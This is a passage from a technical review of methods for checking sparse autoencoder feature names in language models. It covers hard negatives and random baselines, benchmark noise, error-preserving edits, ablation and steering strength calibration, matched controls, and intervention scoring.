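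Some measures distinguish trained autoencoders from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features from image models with human-labelled concepts. Its matching scores fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, while another common interpretability score hardly changed.

### Names that are too broad

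A name may fit many features besides its own, a problem known as descriptive collision. The previous section mentioned a dictionary with 101 features named "plural nouns". Suppose that each of these features fires in one passage per thousand and that no two fire in the same passage. A judge that applies the name without error accepts every passage where any of them fires. For a given feature, recall is 1 and the judge wrongly accepts only about 10 percent of the silent passages. Balanced accuracy is therefore about 0.95, but precision is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

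In two examples from Heap and colleagues, such names arose because the explainer missed a simple pattern. One feature in a random model fired on the fragment "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov". The explainer's name for it began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which fits almost any text. Another feature fired on "Christian", in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", and the explainer gave it a name about proper nouns, objects and places.

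Testing a name on random passages where the feature is silent rarely reveals that the name also fits other features, because few of those passages match the name. The test needs hard negatives, which are passages that fit the name but should not activate the feature. These can come from passages that activate other features with the same name. Controls that swap in the name of a random feature are also too easy, because that name usually describes something unrelated. The control is much stricter when the replacement name comes from a feature that fires on similar text.

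### Features that look like reasoning

A name can also describe a sophisticated ability when the feature only responds to a few words that accompany that ability. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. The solutions contain more reasoning, but also more words such as "wait" and "therefore".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to refute such names. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary passages and measured the change in activation:

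d = (mean with insertion − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded to the inserted words, depending on the combination. This count includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations for the paper's main models, 23 to 66 percent of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). Even so, many of these features fire strongly on a few words in text that contains no reasoning.

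For features that did not respond to insertion, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern to explain the activations and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that contained the pattern, and it had to raise the activation above 50% of the highest value on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning sample that kept the meaning but removed the pattern, and it had to keep the activation below 5% of that value. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

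The standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and such a search might also find counterexamples to many ordinary names. Counterexamples show that a name can fail, but not how often it fails on typical text. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread across many features, or that some features combine verbal cues with aspects of reasoning. Their result is evidence against the narrower claim that these individual features track reasoning itself.

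They offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour verbal cues. Suppose that the activation on reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as "wait", and g is a random vector spread over k − 1 other directions, which represents the many ways to express the same reasoning. Each coordinate of b g then has a typical size of b/√(k − 1). With perpendicular directions, the usual sparsity penalty λ sets to zero any coordinate smaller than λ/2. The more ways there are to express the reasoning, the smaller each coordinate becomes, until nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The expected squared size of what survives is at most

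b² √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The cue lies along a single direction and is easily preserved. The calculation assumes a dictionary that already contains the right directions, so it illustrates a possible bias but does not prove that trained autoencoders have it.

A feature with the wrong name may still affect the output. When Ma and colleagues steered strongly with three of the features, accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent. They call the changes minimal in their abstract, but the largest drop, 24.3 percentage points, is substantial. It could reflect general damage to the model's output, so it does not support the name "reasoning".

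### Whether benchmarks rank autoencoders reliably

Researchers also average naming scores over many features to decide which autoencoder is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the naming score and five other measures in SAEBench, the most widely used set of benchmarks for autoencoders. He first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The naming score averaged 0.839 over 1,000 features, with a standard deviation s of 0.004. For two autoencoders scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95 percent level is

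|Δ|* ≈ 3.93 s

or about 0.016. With 200 features, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, the standard deviation in a related test was about 0.010, so their gap between 0.90 and 0.88 could be noise.

A benchmark can have low noise and still fail to tell similar autoencoders apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measurements clearly distinguished differences between the variants from the effects of training seed and timing, and the naming score was not one of the seven.

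Chanin tested whether the measures reflect quality by training 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He compared each benchmark score with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier, gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones at its standard setting. With 500 features deleted, its correlation with true quality was −0.64. Chanin could not include the naming score because artificial features have no meaning for a judge to describe, so its relation to true quality remains untested.

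Chanin damaged a real autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and observed which scores fell. In one version he shuffled the decoder directions among the features, and in another he gave the autoencoder random weights but kept the average number of active features about the same.

| Autoencoder | Naming score | Sparse probing (five features) | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
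| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

The naming score did not change when every feature received the wrong decoder direction, because the test uses only the encoder. Steering relies on the decoder direction, so a naming score cannot confirm that steering a feature will have the effect its name suggests. The score of 0.694 for random weights is a more useful baseline than zero for judging the original's 0.790.

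### A minimum set of controls

Four controls cover the main sources of inflation. Two of them test individual names and require only more calls to the judge. With *shuffled names*, the judge scores each feature's passages again using another feature's name, and the researcher reports the difference between the two scores. Some replacement names should come from features that fire on similar text. *Hard negatives* should include passages that activate features with the same or a similar name, and passages that lack the named concept but contain words that often activate the feature. Their false-positive rate should have its own column, because many easy negatives would hide it.

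A *name-blind rule*, which answers the test items without using the feature's name, checks whether the data inflates the judge's score. The researcher chooses several such rules in advance, based on the position and number of marks and the order of passages, and reports the best rule's score beside the judge's on the same items. If the rule matches the judge's score, the researcher needs to fix the data before using that score to support any name.

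A *random-dictionary baseline* tests whether the average naming score is evidence that training the autoencoder found better features than random directions would have given. If the baseline scores just as well, the score is not evidence of this, though a name that passes the other controls can still describe its feature accurately. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data and with the same settings as the real autoencoder, with several seeds where possible. Each of their training runs took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, so this control needs the most compute of the four, but one set of baselines serves every name in the dictionary.

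## Editing a feature and measuring what changes

Naming scores leave open what a feature's decoder direction does to the output. Finding out requires an experiment on the running model:

1. Choose prompts on which the feature fires, and unrelated prompts for detecting side effects.
2. Run the model on them without an edit and record the output.
3. Run it again with the feature's activation changed and everything else at that layer left as it was.
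4. Compare the two outputs on a measure chosen in advance.
5. Repeat the edit at several strengths.
6. Repeat the test with control edits, such as random directions or other features, that match the original edit in size or in how much they disturb the output.

### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

The obvious way to edit a feature is to encode h, change one entry of z, decode the result and put it in place of h. This changes more than one feature, because the decoder only approximates h. Lamsiyah and colleagues write e = h − (b + Dz) for the part that the decoder misses, and add it back after the edit:

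h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

This is the error-preserving edit. If only feature j changes, it simplifies to h′ = h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's decoder direction. A null edit, with z′ = z, must leave the output exactly unchanged, which provides a simple check of the code.

Substituting the bare reconstruction removes e along with making the edit. If F is the output measure, the total change is

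F(b + Dz′) − F(h) = [F(b + Dz′) − F(b + Dz)] + [F(b + Dz) − F(h)]

The second bracket does not depend on the edit and can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose 300 perpendicular features of equal size account for 65 percent of the variance in the activations, close to the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet. Each feature then contributes about √(0.65/300) = 0.05 of the activation's length, measured from the average activation, while the error has a length of √0.35 = 0.59. Removing the error therefore moves the activation more than ten times as far as ablating one feature.

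The effect of dropping the reconstruction error depends on the model and the layer. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that substituting the reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The gap generally narrowed when the random moves resembled the variation in real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 responds to reconstructions mostly as it does to its own activations, with a small systematic shift. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), substituting the reconstruction lowered the model's next-token loss by about 0.2. A researcher who edited that reconstruction and compared the result with the original run might credit the feature with an improvement that came from the substitution.

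Another remedy is to compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. This comparison cancels the second bracket, but both runs start from b + Dz, where later layers may respond to the feature differently than they do at h. The error-preserving edit starts from the activation the model produced, but it can still end at one the model would never produce, especially when the edit is large.

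### Ablation, patching and steering

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) represents each kind of edit as a vector added to the activation. The table uses this form for one feature at token t, where zₜ is the activation and d is the feature's decoder direction, which has length 1.

| Edit | Vector added at token t | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
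| Zero ablation | −zₜ d | whether the output depends on the feature being active |
| Mean ablation | (m − zₜ) d, with m the feature's average activation | whether the output depends on how the activation differs from its average |
| Resample ablation | (r − zₜ) d, with r a random draw from the feature's own activations | whether the output depends on the feature having the right value for this text |
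| Patching | (z*ₜ − zₜ) d, with z*ₜ taken from another prompt | whether the feature carries over something of the other prompt's answer |
| Steering | c d, with c chosen by the researcher | what the direction makes the model do |

Zero is a natural reference value for a feature that rarely fires, since the feature is already at zero on most tokens. Mean ablation would switch such a feature on weakly wherever it was silent. For a feature that is active nearly everywhere, zero is unusual, so the mean is a safer choice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* resamples in two ways. The first method draws a new value at every token. The second draws nonzero values only where the feature fires, which changes how strongly it fires but not where.

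Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied it to features that fire on a single vocabulary item, so it was fairly clear what each feature should affect. Zero-ablating one lowered the model's logit for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions across six models. With the Llama Scope autoencoders, however, the token's rank returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96 to 98 percent of the time. An ablation can therefore have a statistically reliable effect on a logit but almost no effect on what the model writes.

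When several features have the same effect, ablating them together can reveal an influence that ablating each one alone does not. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used error-preserving edits to remove nine features at the last token of a prompt, on examples that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 percent on average. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy on that task depends on at least some of these features, but it does not show that any one of the nine is necessary.

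Patching and steering test whether changing a feature is sufficient to produce an effect in a given context. Patching uses activations the model produced on real text, whereas steering can push activations far beyond their natural range. Either method can produce the effect through a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Which tokens to edit

A feature can influence the answer from an earlier token, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Guo and colleagues therefore ablate a feature at every position except the first. In their experiments with GPT-2 and two Gemma models, measuring only at the final token missed the estimated ablation effect of about a third of the selected features. Almost all of these features never fired at that token, so ablating them there alone would have changed nothing.

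The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. The experiments in this section add the direction at the final token only, at every token after the prompt, or at every token including the prompt. Adding the same direction at 200 tokens is a much larger intervention than adding it at one, so a steering strength is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which tokens were steered.

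### Choosing a readout

The log-probability of a chosen answer is a natural way to measure an edit's effect on questions with a known answer. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raised the probability to 0.403. Ablating another barely changed it, although that edit was four times as long, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

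A log-probability changes whenever the logit of any competing token changes. The logit difference between two tokens removes this dependence:

ℓₐ − ℓ_b = log p(a) − log p(b)

The logit difference between tokens a and b measures only the model's preference for a over b, so it misses an edit that raises both equally. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" to measure sentiment after sentences from film reviews. They also tested this readout by editing the text. Deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence moved the logit difference in the expected direction 77 percent of the time, and adding a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence did so 70 percent of the time. If changing the text's actual sentiment moves the readout the wrong way in about a quarter of cases, a feature that does affect sentiment could easily seem to have no effect or the opposite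 one. Most studies of feature edits could run this check with little extra work.

To measure causal influence without choosing any tokens, a researcher can compare the whole next-token distributions before and after the edit:

KL(p₀ ‖ p′) = Σᵥ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p′(v)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the edit changes nothing, and it grows with any change in the prediction, whatever that change means.

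Generated text is the most informative readout for properties such as tone or topic, which no single token captures. It is also the noisiest, because sampling is random and each changed word affects the words that follow. Deciding whether the text fits the feature's name takes a separate test, described in the next section.

### Setting the strength

The same steering coefficient can be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured average activation lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they edited, so they used steering coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. Scaling by activation length makes the edits comparable in size, but edits of equal size can still disturb the output by very different amounts.

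Researchers can instead set the strength by its effect on text unrelated to the feature:

K(c) = average over neutral texts x of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_c(·|x))

They adjust c until K reaches a fixed budget, then run the real test at that strength. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, kept K between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, averaged over neutral prompts, and never used the behaviour of interest to choose c. For small edits along a direction v, they give two approximations:

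K ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Δs ≈ √(2K) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

Here s is the score for the behaviour, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a move in each direction. When K is fixed, the change in s depends on how well v lines up with the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs predictions in general. If only the length c is matched, vᵀFv can still differ between directions, so one direction could change s more than another merely because it disturbs predictions more.

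The same approximation works well for ablations. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used it to predict the KL divergence caused by each of 303 ablations of autoencoder features in Pythia-410M. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured values, compared with 0.896 for predictions from the feature's activation alone. The test covered only ablations, in one dictionary at one layer, so it does not establish that the approximation holds for strong steering.

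*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that KL divergence rose almost linearly with steering strength over the range tested, whereas the formula predicts a quadratic rise, so the formula may not hold there. All seven successful steering runs had a divergence below 12, but so did 12 runs scored as failures, three of which were scoring errors. A KL limit can therefore rule out successful steering when divergence is very high, but it can't confirm success. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that interventions with equal KL on neutral text may disrupt the task by different amounts, so damage to the task needs to be measured separately.

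### Intervention attribution as a screen

Running a separate edit for each of a million features on many prompts is expensive. Intervention attribution estimates the effects from the gradient ∇F(h), which gives the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation moves in each direction. For an edit Δ(h), Guo and colleagues define it as

α(Δ) = E[ Δ(h)ᵀ ∇F(h) ]

where E is the average over prompts. For a zero ablation of feature j, with gₜ the gradient at token t, this becomes

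αⱼ = −E[ Σₜ zₜⱼ dⱼᵀgₜ ]

One forward and one backward pass per prompt give every gₜ, and each feature then takes only a few multiplications. Activations and gradients should be multiplied before averaging, because a feature that rarely fires may do so just where the output is most sensitive to it, and multiplying the two averages can hide this.

Guo and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of real edits on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For very small steering steps, the two matched almost exactly. For ablations with a nonzero effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. At a steering strength equal to the feature's maximum activation, the sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features. Because people often steer well above a feature's natural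 range, estimates that are accurate for ablation may be inaccurate for the edit they intend to make.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes along the path of the edit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the true effect of an edit δ as

F(h + δ) − F(h) = ∇F·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The attribution keeps only the first term. The second comes mostly from the layers after the edit, and in their experiments the curvature of the edited component itself had almost no correlation with it. They propose a reliability score,

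R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇F·δ|)

A score near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Computing this second term takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, so researchers can screen every component with the first term and correct only those with a high R. For large edits, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps, which reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. Their tests covered attention heads and neurons, so how well R flags unreliable estimates for autoencoder features is still unknown. For a short list of features, running the real edit is simpler and measures the effect directly.

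An average effect near zero can also mislead, because a feature's effects cancel out if it strongly raises the output on some prompts and lowers it on others. Reporting the average absolute effect alongside α reveals such cases.

The gradient must come from the model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed instead computed attributions for classifiers trained to predict sentiment from feature activations. Three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the steering effects in GPT-2. The methods correlated with each other because they were applied to the same classifier, which GPT-2 does not use. A later section compares attribution with other ways of selecting features.

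### Matched controls

Almost any large edit to a model's activations changes its output, so an effect is evidence about a particular feature only if comparable edits do not produce it. The most common comparison is with random vectors of the same length. These are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to the target feature and to most other things the model represents.

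Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector for resisting a user's false claims in Qwen3-14B, which they built by averaging the differences between activations on paired examples. This is not an autoencoder feature, but the problem of choosing controls is the same. They compared the vector's effect of 4.23 on a score with the effects of three sets of 320 control directions, all at the same KL divergence on neutral text.

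| Control directions | Effect that 5 percent of controls exceed | Controls above the target | Spread of cosine similarity with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random within the eight main directions of activation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Same construction, with the sign of each pair flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

One random direction in twenty produced more than half of the target's effect, so even this control can have a substantial effect. The target's effect was clearly larger than that of any random direction, but four of the directions with flipped signs exceeded it. Those four were near copies of the target, with cosine similarities to it of 0.80 to 0.93. A sound feature can fail a strict control if the control includes near copies of the feature's own direction, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the similarities beside the result.

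The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. With B controls, the minimum is 1/(B + 1). Correcting for tests against three sets of controls multiplies the p-value by three, so with 100 controls per set, a feature that beats every control still gets a corrected p-value of about 0.03.

Other features from the same dictionary are usually a better comparison for an autoencoder feature than random directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) paired features whose decoder vectors favoured a coherent set of tokens with features that had no such pattern. Both members of a pair fired at the same position in the same prompt, and their decoder vectors differed in length by at most 5 percent. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the output by a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for its partner.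 The two edits could still differ in size, because ablating a feature removes a vector of length zⱼ‖dⱼ‖, which depends on the activation zⱼ as well as the decoder length ‖dⱼ‖. A researcher can rule out edit size as an explanation by matching zⱼ‖dⱼ‖.

### One feature at several strengths

Researchers often validate a name by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength, steered features alone and in groups, and tested random directions for comparison. They call this set of experiments a steering grid. They ran most of it on Qwen3-1.7B, with repeats on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

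One Qwen feature had the working name "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most included phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The feature was steered at five strengths on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers per question. In the table, lexical diversity is the share of distinct words in an answer, relative to that share in the unedited answers. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and meets a minimum level of diversity.

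| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as degenerate | Lexical diversity | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Strengthening and weakening the feature both made disclaimers rarer. If the name described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should have kept them at least as common. At +500 the model often changed voice and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1,000 the disclaimers were gone, and the model repeated the contemplative phrases in a loop. A researcher who tested only −1,000 would have seen disclaimers almost disappear and concluded that the name was right.

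The change of voice at +500 is real, but only 12 of the 96 answers were intact. Steering a similarly named feature in Gemma at −200 gave a cleaner result. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, and the share in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6 to 100 percent. Lexical diversity stayed at 0.98, and 88.9 percent of the answers were intact.

A fall at high strength can reflect broken output rather than a second effect of the feature. For another Qwen feature, named for metaphysical questions, philosophical vocabulary also fell, from 51.4 percent of answers at +500 to 1.4 percent at +1,000, but 88.9 percent of the answers at +1,000 were word loops or nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched their top 50 Qwen features automatically for changes of voice. The search flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the text, and missed the disclaimer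 feature because its rule did not fit that case. It is therefore unknown how common such changes are.

### Three features together

The second part of the grid combined the disclaimer feature with one named for philosophy of mind and one named for wonder and the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 did not damage answers to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting all three at that strength did damage those answers. The model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes and misspelled headings, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

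Adding three directions also makes a longer edit. The sum of these three has a length of 1.91, so the joint edit at 500 is about as long as a single edit at 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with single and random directions at 1,000, where all the edits changed the activation's length and angle by similar amounts. A detector for placeholder text gave these results:

| Edit | Answers with placeholder text | 95 percent interval |
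|---|---|---|
| Three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8 to 18.7% |
| Philosophy-of-mind feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2 to 6.0% |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.11 to 0.54% |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) | 0 to 1.1% |

The joint edit clearly differs from random directions and from the other sets of three. Editing the other sets also damaged the answers, 8 to 54 percent of which were flagged as degenerate, but the damage was of a different kind. The evidence that the joint edit differs from a single-feature edit is weaker because the intervals overlap slightly. On Llama, subtracting one feature and subtracting all three, with edits of nearly the same size, reduced diversity about equally, to 0.27 and 0.30, while random directions left it at 0.90. Part of the joint effect on Llama comes from the size of the edit.

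Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the three features as individually substitutable but jointly necessary for writing grounded text. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since it doesn't establish that the unedited model needs these features to write a recipe. They chose the features for firing more on introspective answers than on recipes, and they subtracted a fixed vector at every token whether or not a feature was active. This subtraction can push the activations into a range that the model never uses. Zero-ablating the three features together would directly test whether the model needs them.

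Matching the size of the edits also changed a result for amplification. At +500, amplifying the three features together put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9 percent of unrelated answers, while amplifying the philosophy-of-mind feature alone put it into none. Amplifying that feature alone at +1,000, which matches the size of the joint edit, put it into 55.6 percent. Most of the original difference therefore came from the size of the edit.

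### Detecting collapsed text

The standard detector in these experiments flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It flagged none of the unrelated answers from the joint edit at +500, even though their lexical diversity was 0.35 and none were intact. The model was repeating whole phrases, which none of the three rules can detect.

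Many researchers also check how predictable the steered text is to the unedited model, assuming that broken text will be surprising. Here the check gave the wrong result for two features. At +500, the disclaimer feature produced text with 6.8 times the usual surprise per token, partly because a new voice is unexpected, so the text failed the check. The feature that the automatic search wrongly flagged produced strings of words separated by commas. This text passed with only 1.3 times the usual surprise, because repetition is easy to predict.

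Measuring diversity is not enough by itself either. Another set of three features had a diversity score of 1.17, higher than that of the unedited text, yet the standard detector flagged 54 percent of its answers. Repetition and disorder need separate measures. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not calibrate their measures against human ratings. Reading a sample of answers at each strength is still the best safeguard.

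### Side effects and attempts to predict them

Testing every candidate feature for side effects takes many runs, so in 2026 researchers tried to predict them from the dictionary. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models by adding one unit of the decoder direction at the last token. He measured whether each feature changed the logits in a consistent direction across contexts:

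stability = average of |cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)|

Here Δℓᵢ is the change in the logits in context i, and Δℓ̄ is its average. He also counted how many features at a later layer moved by more than 0.05. His main measure of side effects was this count divided by the size of the change in the logits.

He then tried to predict these results from statistics available before steering, including how close the feature's decoder direction is to others, how often the feature fires together with other features, and how widely its direction spreads over the vocabulary in the logit lens. The first two columns of numbers below are rank correlations between the predicted and actual counts of later features that moved. The last column compares new features that the method predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy.

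| Model | Geometry alone | All statistics except activation size | Features predicted to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 | more stable, fewer side effects |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.61 | more stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.38 | slightly fewer side effects |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | fewer side effects |

The predictions are informative, but no single statistic works well across models. The best predictor was crowding among decoder directions in GPT-2 and spread over the vocabulary in Llama. In the comparison on new features, only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and each group had only 25 to 32 features. The measure of side effects is also indirect, because steering has to work through later layers and a change in a later feature may be part of the intended effect.

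*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to predict how strongly a feature must be steered. For each feature related to refusal, the study measured the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B at the same layer. The relationship was weaker in Llama and disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. Crowding helps predict which features need more strength than others, but it hardly predicts the strength itself.

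Khan and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between features. Steering a feature also pushes the activation along neighbouring decoder directions, and the features that were easiest to steer had neighbours more closely aligned with refusal. If the neighbours represented something else, the same overlap would cause side effects. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 did disturb more of the later features. Choosing features because they respond to weak steering could therefore favour those whose steering changes more than intended. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so nobody has yet tested this trade-off on the same set of features.

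## Testing whether the effect matches the name

Ablating a feature named "legal terms" could produce the same KL divergence whether the edit removed legal vocabulary or made the model stop using commas, so measuring effect agreement requires comparing the name with what changed. Usually a researcher gives a judge text that the model wrote with the edit applied and measures how well the judge can match it to the name.

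### Raising the probability of the name

Paulo and colleagues call their test *intervention scoring*:

1. Take 30 passages of web text in which the feature fires, some weakly and some strongly, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. Let the model continue each passage by up to eight tokens, once unedited and once with a multiple of the feature's decoder direction added at the last prompt token and every later one.
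3. Give each text to the judge, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and record the probability that the judge assigns to the feature's name as the continuation.
4. Average the difference in log-probability between steered and unsteered text.

As a formula, the score is

S = E[ log p(name | steered text) − log p(name | unsteered text) ]

where E is the average over prompts. An S of 0 means that steering made the name no more likely, and an S of 0.7 means that it roughly doubled the name's probability in a typical case. Subtracting the second term stops a name from scoring well just because its words are common, or because the prompt was already about that subject.

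Scores are comparable only at a fixed steering strength. Strong enough steering makes almost any model repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and a judge can easily label such text. The "hair" feature described earlier would probably score highest at the strength where the model writes nothing but "hair". Paulo and colleagues therefore search for the coefficient that brings the average KL divergence between the edited and unedited predictions to within 10 percent of a target, and compare features only at the same target.

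The test used two baselines, one with the names shuffled among the features and one with a random autoencoder. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the real features with their own names scored higher than both baselines, and their lead over random features grew with stronger steering. Scores were also higher in later layers, but random directions had no nameable effect even there.

In this experiment, the explainer departed from the usual procedure by writing the names after seeing which tokens each edit made more likely. The scores are therefore evidence that many features have effects that a short name can describe. They are not evidence that the features' existing names describe those effects. A researcher can test an existing name by putting it into the same formula. The shuffled names should be of similar length, because the log-probability is a sum over the name's tokens and longer names can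 get larger scores.

### Picking the steered text out of three

Intervention scoring has no natural threshold for accepting a name. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiple-choice question instead. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens while the feature's activation stays at a fixed value on every token. Each prompt runs at four values, two positive and two negative, chosen to give a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5 from the unedited model, which produces 12 short texts. Steering two randomly chosen features produces two more sets of 12. GPT-4o mini then receives the name and all three sets and picks the set that matches the name, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

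One correct choice is therefore weak evidence for one name. A worthless name passes one test in three, though it would pass three tests in a row, each with fresh texts and fresh comparison features, only about 4 percent of the time. Averages over many names are more informative. If the judge recognises a share m of the matches and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

a = m + (1 − m)/3

so an accuracy of 50 percent means that the judge recognised only a quarter of the matches.

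To check the judge, three graduate students answered the same question for 100 features. A statistical test supported using the judge in place of a human annotator, with an allowance of 0.15 in the judge's favour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test on 800 Gemma 2 2B features with KL targets of 0.5 and 1. The results were similar, but more of the text was degenerate.

The test does not distinguish a feature that promotes a concept from one that suppresses it. Half of the texts are generated with the feature set to a negative activation, which these autoencoder features never have in the unedited model, and a name can pass because it describes those texts. Showing the judge only the texts from positive activations would test whether strengthening a feature named X produces more X.

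The choice is also fairly easy, because the two random features used for comparison usually have little to do with the name. A feature named "legal terms" could pass against texts about cooking and football even if its real effect were a formal tone. Using comparison features with similar names would make the test stricter, just as hard negatives make a naming test stricter.

### Input and output scores

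Arad and colleagues do without a judge by doing without a written name. In its place they use ℓ, the feature's list of 20 logit-lens tokens. The input score, described earlier for "primary" and "hair", is

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

where T is the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, taken from 20 to 100 sentences.

For the output score, the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the researcher raises the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. The score is the resulting change in a rank-weighted probability:

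P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

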